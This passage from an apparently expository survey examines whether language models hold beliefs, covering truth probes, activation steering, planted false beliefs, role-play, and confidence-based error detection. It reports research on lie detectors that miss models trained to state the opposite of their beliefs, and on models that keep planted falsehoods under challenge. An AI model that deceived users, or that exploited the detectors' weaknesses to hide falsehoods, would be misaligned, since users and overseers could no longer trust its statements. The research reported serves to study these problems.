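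The experiment with misleading prompts bears more directly on belief. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the models to imitate the errors. Most models were hardly affected. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose accuracy with direct prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have given false answers while its activations still carried the true ones.

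A footnote weakens that reading. UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual prompt may have confused it without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depends on which activations CCS uses. The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as with direct prompting.

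### Changing answers from the inside

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. For example, a probe might recover a sentence's length from the model's activations even if length has no effect on whether the model judges the sentence true. To find out whether a truth direction affects the model's answers, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the answers change.

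In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA to train a separate probe for each attention head in LLaMA-7B. An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. The best probe told true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, which they reported as about 40 points higher than the model's accuracy when it wrote its own answers. That gap overstates how much the model failed to express, because a probe can get half the answers right by guessing, while a model writing its own answers has no such 50% baseline.

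Their intervention changes the output of the heads whose probes were most accurate. As the model generates each token, software shifts each of these heads' activations by a fixed amount along that head's own truth direction:

new activation = old activation + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α, which is the same for every head, sets the strength of the push. Li and colleagues compared several directions, choosing the best strength for each, and tested them on questions they hadn't used to find the direction:

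| Direction of the shift | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| No shift | 31.6% |
| Random | 32.3% |
| Found by CCS | 34.7% |
| Weights of the trained probe | 36.3% |
| From the average false to the average true activation | 45.1% |

The random shift made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the model. This result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that something along the truth direction influences what the model writes. The effect was larger in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, where truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

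That something may not be a belief about the facts. TruthfulQA rewards caution, and stronger shifts made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often. But such caution can't explain much of Alpaca's gain, because its combined score for truthful and informative answers also doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%. A general tendency to contradict popular claims could explain more of it. That tendency should be less useful on ordinary trivia, and when Li's group applied the same shift there, scores rose only from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

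Cho and colleagues have since found similar effects in newer models. Shifting activations along their correctness direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. When they erased the directions that carried the signal, their probes did no better than chance. This shows that the probes depended on those directions, but not that the model needs them to answer correctly.

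### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much factual knowledge a model contains but doesn't express. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. If a question has two correct and four incorrect candidates, there are eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher, similar to an AUROC for a single question. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its activations ranks answers better than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

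Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model graded the answers. If the reference answer never came up, they added it to the candidate answers. They then ranked the candidates separately by likelihood, length-adjusted likelihood, P(True), and the score from a linear probe trained on other questions.

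The probe scored highest for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best output measure's (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output measure, so a model can often identify a correct answer that it is unlikely to write.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck, since with 20 wrong candidates a random ranking would put the right answer first about 5% of the time. Luck is less likely where the model had produced many different wrong answers.

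One example asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
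| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The three views of belief give different results here. Gemma usually answers "BMW", its P(True) is above 0.9 for four candidates that can't all be right, and the probe ranks Volvo Buses first. Gekhman and colleagues count the probe's ranking as perfect knowledge. But the probe gives all six candidates less than 0.5, so using it to judge each answer separately would mean rejecting them all. Both correct answers also contain a word from the question, and a probe that favoured such answers would have ranked them first too.

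The hidden knowledge had limited practical use. When Gekhman's group used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them. The facts tested are mostly obscure, so a model is more likely to lack information than to repeat a popular myth.

The definition also leaves out related facts. Gekhman and colleagues accept that knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that it is in France, but they didn't test for this. Gemma's scores for the B58 don't show whether the model would also call it a bus.

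## The view that a belief must also be coherent, stable and used

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe's ranking of possible answers to judge whether Gemma knew who makes the Volvo B58. A person who knew this would also use it in other ways, such as going to the right dealer for spare parts. On the fourth view, an answer or internal state counts as a belief only if it similarly affects other behavior and stays the same under rewording and mild objections.

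### Why an answer or a probe score is not enough

We infer what people believe from what they do as well as what they say. If someone keeps investing in the stock market, we infer that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that we have much less evidence of this kind for a language model, because its behaviour consists only of text. Anything in the prompt can affect that text, so no wording of a question can show what the model "really" thinks independently of the prompt.

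They illustrate the trouble with probes by imagining a man who forecasts share prices by reversing whatever his uncle predicts, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares on the opposite assumption. A probe can likewise make accurate predictions from information that the model uses differently or not at all.

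More convincing evidence would come from a task in which the belief matters but nobody mentions it. If a model believes that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, it should probably include a question about the habit when it writes a questionnaire on arthritis risk. A model that had only memorised the saying might leave that question out.

### Probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann first looked for a simpler kind of consistency. They trained probes on LLaMA-30b using Azaria and Mitchell's method and statements, and kept the best of ten for each test. They then added "not" to some of the statements. Anyone who believes that the Earth orbits the sun will reject "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", so a probe that reads beliefs should do about as well on both. These are its accuracies at three of the model's layers:

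| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, no negated statements in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, with the original facts and negated statements about companies in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The scores in the second row are well below that, which suggests that the probes partly ignored the "not". A probe that ignored it completely would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, and would score roughly 17% at the last layer. The third row is more damaging because those probes had been trained on the original version of every test statement with its label, as well as 550 examples of how negation works, and still did little better than guessing.

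Contrast-consistent search, the method that finds a truth direction without labels, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained a probe with it on pairs of a sentence and its negation. The probe's loss was very low, but its accuracy was between 50.2% and 56.8%, and the scoring method cannot give less than 50%. At two of the three layers, the probe gave an average probability of at least 0.968 to sentences without a negation and at most 0.035 to those with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", although Burns and colleagues' normalisation is meant to prevent this.

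Better training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can label only settled claims, and most settled truths are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth will pass the same tests. Dropping the labels doesn't help, because the probabilities that a claim is commonly believed and that it isn't sum to one, just as the probabilities that it is true and that it is false do.

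### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

One explanation for these failures is that there are no beliefs to find. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two well-known versions of this view. In 2021, Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", arguing that it stitches together word sequences without reference to their meaning. In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. On his account, saying that a model knows something is like saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is.

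Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. A model trained only to predict might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict. A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), adds the example of human evolution, which selected for reproduction but still produced animals that are right about many things.

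This is a good answer to the claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any model has them. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some environments put little pressure on a creature to form accurate beliefs, and that some even favour having none. They conclude that whether a model has beliefs is largely an empirical question. The answer may also vary by subject. Predicting what people write about knuckles requires information about what people say about them, and the medical facts may add little.

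### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer. Contrast-consistent search failed this standard on the negated pairs, because its probabilities were consistent but hardly better than chance. The standard applies only to easy, settled questions, so a model can meet it and still have false beliefs about other things. Similarly, when we try to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we start by assuming that they are right about obvious things, such as whether it's raining. Once a measure works on easy questions, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence,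 but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet.

Coherence means that the readings roughly obey the rules of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A probe that gives 0.9 to both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation is incoherent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to one.

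Herrmann and Levinstein also propose uniformity, which means that a single way of reading the model should work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark's probes failed this standard on LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth direction for "larger than" was the reverse of the one for "smaller than". Uniformity is the easiest standard to dispute, because a model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. Without it, researchers couldn't trust a probe on questions they can't answer themselves, which is where they most need one.

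The standard of use requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to write. The forecasts in the story about the uncle fail this standard because he never acts on them. To test a model for use, a researcher can tell it that it's raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher then pushes its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model chooses the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the belief. In practice, researchers often don't know what output to expect, because the effect of a belief depends on what else drives the output. More accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things.

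A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how fully it must meet them to count as a belief. That is fair, since people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, but it means two researchers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has a belief. The standards also don't cover stability over time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, but they leave this for later work.

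### Why researchers plant false beliefs

On most questions, a good measure of belief and a good measure of truth give the same result. Cakes usually bake at 350°F, and a capable model presumably believes this. A probe that classifies the statement as true could be detecting either that it is true or that the model believes it.

Researchers can distinguish a measure of a model's beliefs from a measure of truth by training the model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. If the training works, the belief measure should switch to 450°F, while the truth measure should stay at 350°F. The researchers chose the falsehood, so they know where the two measures should differ. With a natural misconception, they would first have to work out whether the model accepts it, which is what they are trying to measure.

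Researchers who plant a claim in a model through training still need evidence that the model believes the claim and hasn't just learned to repeat it. If they plant it by training on thousands of documents, they also make it common in the training text, so a measure that tracks the planted claim could be tracking text frequency instead of belief.

### How deep the planted beliefs go

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, such as a report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, including one that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

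- A prompt that argues for the claim. They had another model write 20 versions and used the most convincing one.
- A direct edit to the parts of the model that store a fact, which changes "350°F" to "450°F".
- Further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false temperature. Models that had received the prompt or the documents generally applied the false claims, except some of the most blatant ones. Models with the direct edit mostly did not apply the false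 claims.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the prompt often gave up the claim, but models trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

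Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never really believed the claim. That is plausible, but a prompt is an instruction, and a later instruction can cancel it. A prompted model might therefore drop a claim to follow the newer instruction, regardless of what it believes.

Probes alone would not have revealed this difference. Slocum's group trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. After either the prompt or the documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, even though the prompted claims failed under pressure.

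Slocum and colleagues did find differences with a harsher test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a new probe to pick out the false ones. It succeeded for most claims, but among those planted with synthetic documents, it missed all the false news from after the model's training data ended and three of the five false claims about earlier events. The researchers caution that a model may represent a planted claim differently and still believe it. Their probe appears to have relied partly on how normal a claim seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

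One model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone could mislead, because the physics answers suggest that the model believed the law and the criticism suggests that it didn't. On the fourth view, the model has at most a partial belief.

### From belief to action

Researchers can also use planted claims to test whether a model uses a belief. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about why people use AI chatbots. One set of documents described users as mostly trying to help others, and another described them as mostly trying to exploit others. The researchers had fitted a truth direction to the original model, using plain and negated statements about cities and translations. In each copy, the account it was trained on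 scored as truer along that direction than the alternatives, and this held when the researchers negated the claims.

The copies then played a trust game, in which each starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. When shown a record of ten exchanges in which the player had returned little, the copies trained on exploitative users sent a person $0.08 on average, but sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. This suggests they were acting on a belief about people, not just avoiding a bad bet.

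Beliefs about the return can't fully explain some of the other results. When a chatbot user had a record of generosity, the copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 and those trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, although both groups expected similar returns ($14.90 and $15.20). The training may also have changed how generous the models were, which is the difficulty Herrmann and Levinstein raise about testing whether a model uses a belief.

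*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe. Cooney verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Another model that read the written reasoning did best, with 82% accuracy when true and false statements counted equally, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Any test with planted beliefs similarly favors detectors that resemble the method used to confirm those beliefs.

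### Playing a character

Shanahan later developed a different objection with colleagues in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. The model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows the range as the conversation continues. On this account, we can say the character believes something without attributing the belief to the model. If a chatbot says a hundred times that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, this may show only that the same prompt keeps producing the same character.

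The best reply is that an actor who plays a flat-Earther still knows the shape of the Earth. If a model keeps a record of the facts whichever character it plays, and uses that record, the record is a good candidate for the model's own belief. Whether such a record exists is an empirical question.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated this with ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. For each one, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", and compared them with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both groups are false, a difference between them should reflect the character's opinions and not the truth.

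When told to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in the role whenever the researchers asked about its identity. For each character, they also trained two copies of the model. One learned from 300 answers written in the character's voice. The other went through Open Character Training, a longer process that teaches the model a written description of the character's outlook and has it describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful much more widely.

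They measured how far each kind of training moved a probe's score for the false statements, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also had the model assert each claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by what it had said. A further question tested whether it reasoned from the claim. These are the results for Llama:

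| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row supports the comparison with an actor. The models talked like Darwin but usually withdrew his errors when challenged, often while staying in character. The same models stood by 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so a tendency to agree with the user doesn't fully explain the withdrawals. The last row is harder to compare with the others because it uses different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities.

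In the middle row, the model defended the character's errors about as often as the misaligned model defended its own, but its probe score moved less than half as far. Models with Open Character Training also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Sturgeon and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between playing a role and realising it, and this training seems to have moved the model part of the way from playing the character to realising it. If a character's opinions came to guide everything a model did, it would be hard to say how they differed from the model's own.

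The probe scores call for some caution. After training on 300 answers, the old errors had an average score of 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. That was already much higher than an ordinary falsehood scores, perhaps because the errors are plausible, and Sturgeon's group accept that their probes might track likelihood instead of belief. The scores did match the models' behaviour to some extent, as the models maintained about 7% of claims with low scores and 27% of those with high ones.

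Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found less reassuring results in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the task was to separate right from wrong answers given by the same character. Part of the difference may be that Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements they had supplied in the user's message, while these were answers the models had generated in character. It remains uncertain whether a model keeps a record of the facts whatever role it plays, and whether current probes can read it.

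### How much other information a belief survives

In the experiments with planted facts and characters, researchers test stability by arguing with the model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead measures it internally, by what else the model finds plausible. Suppose a model is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris, although it gives both the same probability.

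Their measure adapts a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a belief must remain probable given anything else that the believer doesn't reject. They turn this all-or-nothing rule into a score:

γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here P is the belief, x is any other claim that the model doesn't reject, and t is the threshold for belief. Suppose t is 0.5 and there are four such claims. If the probability that Oslo is in Norway is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 given the first three, but 0.2 given the fourth, that Oslo is in Sweden, then γ is 3/4.

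To estimate the score, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. They counted statements classified as true as the model's beliefs, and those classified as either true or neither as claims the model doesn't reject. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigned to any belief. They then applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

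They tested 12 models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability (typically 39% to 47%), so the stability score also reflects something else, though it is less clear what. The claims that a model doesn't reject include many about other cities, and some about invented ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Learning about Norminsk shouldn't change a belief about Oslo. A low score may therefore often mean that irrelevant text disturbs the probe, not that the belief conflicts with the model's other beliefs.

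Dies and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model about each, and then disagreed with its answer three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and in 24 combinations the 95% confidence interval included zero. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under challenge would count as less stable.

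A high score does not indicate whether the belief is true. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement would be highly stable if it resisted all counterevidence. If a model judged that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, kept that judgement against all counterevidence, and applied it consistently in its advice and reasoning, the misconception would count as a genuine belief under the fourth view.

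## Whether confidence can reveal errors a model repeats

Software that checks a chatbot's answers often treats low confidence as a warning. This works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. But on the two views that read belief from a model's outputs, the model believes any answer it always gives or rates as probably true, and there is no reason to expect its confidence to fall just because the belief is false. On the view that belief is an internal state, a model might repeat an error while its activations still mark the answer as false. It therefore matters for the theory of belief, as well as for catching mistakes, how well each method detects repeated errors.

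### Sixteen matching answers

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguished mistakes a model repeats from those it doesn't. They took a model's answer to a question at temperature 0 and then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any of them differs in meaning.

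Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on these settings. Suppose a model gives a misconception 80% of the time at temperature 1 and the truth the other 20%. At temperature 0.5, the misconception's share rises to about 94%, so the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is about 40%, compared with less than 4% at temperature 1. Some self-consistent errors may therefore come from models that would sometimes give the right answer at a higher temperature.

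Tan's group counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA (general trivia). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 60 and 100, the large model makes less than half as many errors overall, but it repeats 63% of them every time, compared with 25% for the small model.

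### How well each method detects them

To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, with the same number of errors in both. One set mixed correct answers with self-consistent errors only, and the other mixed them with inconsistent errors only. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
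|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail, because it measures only disagreement between samples, and the researchers had selected the errors for their lack of disagreement. It can even do worse than guessing, because a few correct answers come with a sample that disagrees. Suppose every error has an entropy of 0, and so do 92% of the correct answers. No error then has higher entropy than a correct answer, and because ties count half, the AUROC is 0.46, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

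The results for the other methods are more informative, because a model could repeat an answer and still give it a low P(True). Models did this to some extent, and P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors across four models and both question sets. Probes trained on the same question set scored between 0.75 and 0.86.

The views of belief therefore conflict on these errors. On the second view, the model believes all of them, because it gives the same answer every time. But P(True) and the probes rank many of them below correct answers, so on the first and third views the model holds some of them less firmly, or not at all. The probes' higher scores may not be evidence of a hidden belief in the truth, because Tan's group trained the probes on labelled mistakes. A probe could learn from those labels that a model is bad at, say, chemistry questions, without detecting that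 any particular answer is false.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from this sort of training. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. This quantity resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), the probability that a model will answer a question correctly.

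They compared these predictions with two quantities. One was the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gave to the correct option. The other was its output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here M is the number of options, p is the probability of each option, and the sum is over all options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts it all on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

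Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one wrong option out of four and 0.01 on each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01. H is about 0.17 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score for this question should be close to zero if it follows accuracy and close to 0.9 if it follows consistency.

Before training, the confidence that the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data. But which quantity the predictions followed more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

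| Subject | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions, so the model could learn how well it did on very similar problems. The medical test covered different topics from the training data. The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option, and its confidence on the test never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess.

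Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. Predictions read from halfway through the network still followed consistency, so the models weren't just copying their final answer probabilities. However, those predictions largely lost the ability to follow accuracy.

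Yax's group compares the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, but it learns where it tends to fail only from its results, as an outside observer would. The group suggests that a model may be unable to detect, on its own, errors that it makes very consistently. This reading is reasonable, but the results come from fairly small models that answered without written reasoning. The correlation with accuracy is also still high, at 0.81, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right.

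The result suggests that training a model on a list of labelled myths would lower its confidence in similar myths. But the model would probably stay as confident as before in a myth unlike any on the list.

### Confidence on misconceptions

On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for P(True) and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Across the four models compared, P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and semantic entropy between 0.55 and 0.60.

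P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for Qwen2-7B on three ordinary question sets, covering science, common sense and fact-checking. A developer who tested P(True) only on those sets would not have seen that it fails on misconceptions.

As in Yax's experiment, the probes worked best on questions like the labelled ones they were trained on. Those trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the ordinary question sets. On HaluEval, another test of false answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. Training on several question sets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

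TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of repeated errors. Cho's group gave the models true and false answers from the test and recorded their activations, so some of the false answers may be ones the models would never give. The results show that confidence separates popular falsehoods from truths poorly, but not how many of those falsehoods each model would repeat.

### Reasoning makes errors more alike

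Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. One might hope that this would help to expose errors, because faulty reasoning can go wrong in different ways and lead to different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. Each answered five sets of mathematics and exam questions eight times. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

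C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer appears. If six of the eight answers are wrong, and four are the same while the other two differ from those four and from each other, C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six are the same, C is 1.

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the match rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The increase remained when Althoubi counted only the problems the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

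But reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement between samples was still a good guide to correctness, though slightly less so with reasoning, where AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, than without it, where they ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

Althoubi tried giving confident answers more weight in 280 combinations of voting method, model and question set, and none significantly improved on a plain majority vote. With reasoning on, a high probability for the smaller Qwen3 model's final answer became a sign of error. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so that probability may reflect how firmly the answer was settled instead of how good the reasoning was.

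*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) found a different pattern when 38 models answered 60 graduate economics problems five times each at temperature 0. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models tended to change their answers between runs. The two results are hard to compare because Akimitsu compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same one. Temperature 0 also leaves little room for variation when a model answers directly, but small differences in computation can still change the course of a long chain of reasoning.

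In one experiment in Akimitsu's study, adding an irrelevant passage to problems reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but the models' answers were just as stable as before, averaging about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means no change in five attempts. On average, the models also rated the altered problems as easier.

### Agreement without extra evidence

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer even when they are drawn independently. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time. About 30 of 50 samples will then contain that answer. They all reflect one preference in the model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 experts who had each looked up the answer.

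In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much agreement such preferences explain. For each run in which a wrong answer was the most common, they estimated the model's preferences from its other runs on the same question, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. In the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition without answer options. In five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. A simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly over the alternatives reproduced only 34–55% for GPT-4.1.

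More samples would therefore measure the preference more precisely without showing whether the preferred answer is true. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the source of the preferences, which could come from a trap in the question as easily as from a common misconception. The contrast between GPT-4.1 and the open models is also hard to interpret, because the GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who wrote their own prompts, while the open models all answered under one fixed procedure.

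### Which errors confidence does reveal

The obvious reply to all this is that confidence still catches most errors. This can be true, but it depends on the mix. With the same correct answers in both comparisons, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error. Using semantic entropy's scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, if 20% of the errors are self-consistent, the overall figure is about 0.80:

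0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88 ≈ 0.80

If 60% of the errors are self-consistent, it falls to about 0.63. Semantic entropy could therefore become a worse detector as models improve, because larger models make fewer of the errors it can find.

Confidence is most useful for detecting errors on obscure facts and calculations, where wrong answers tend to vary from sample to sample. It is least useful when most samples give the same wrong answer, as can happen with a popular misconception.

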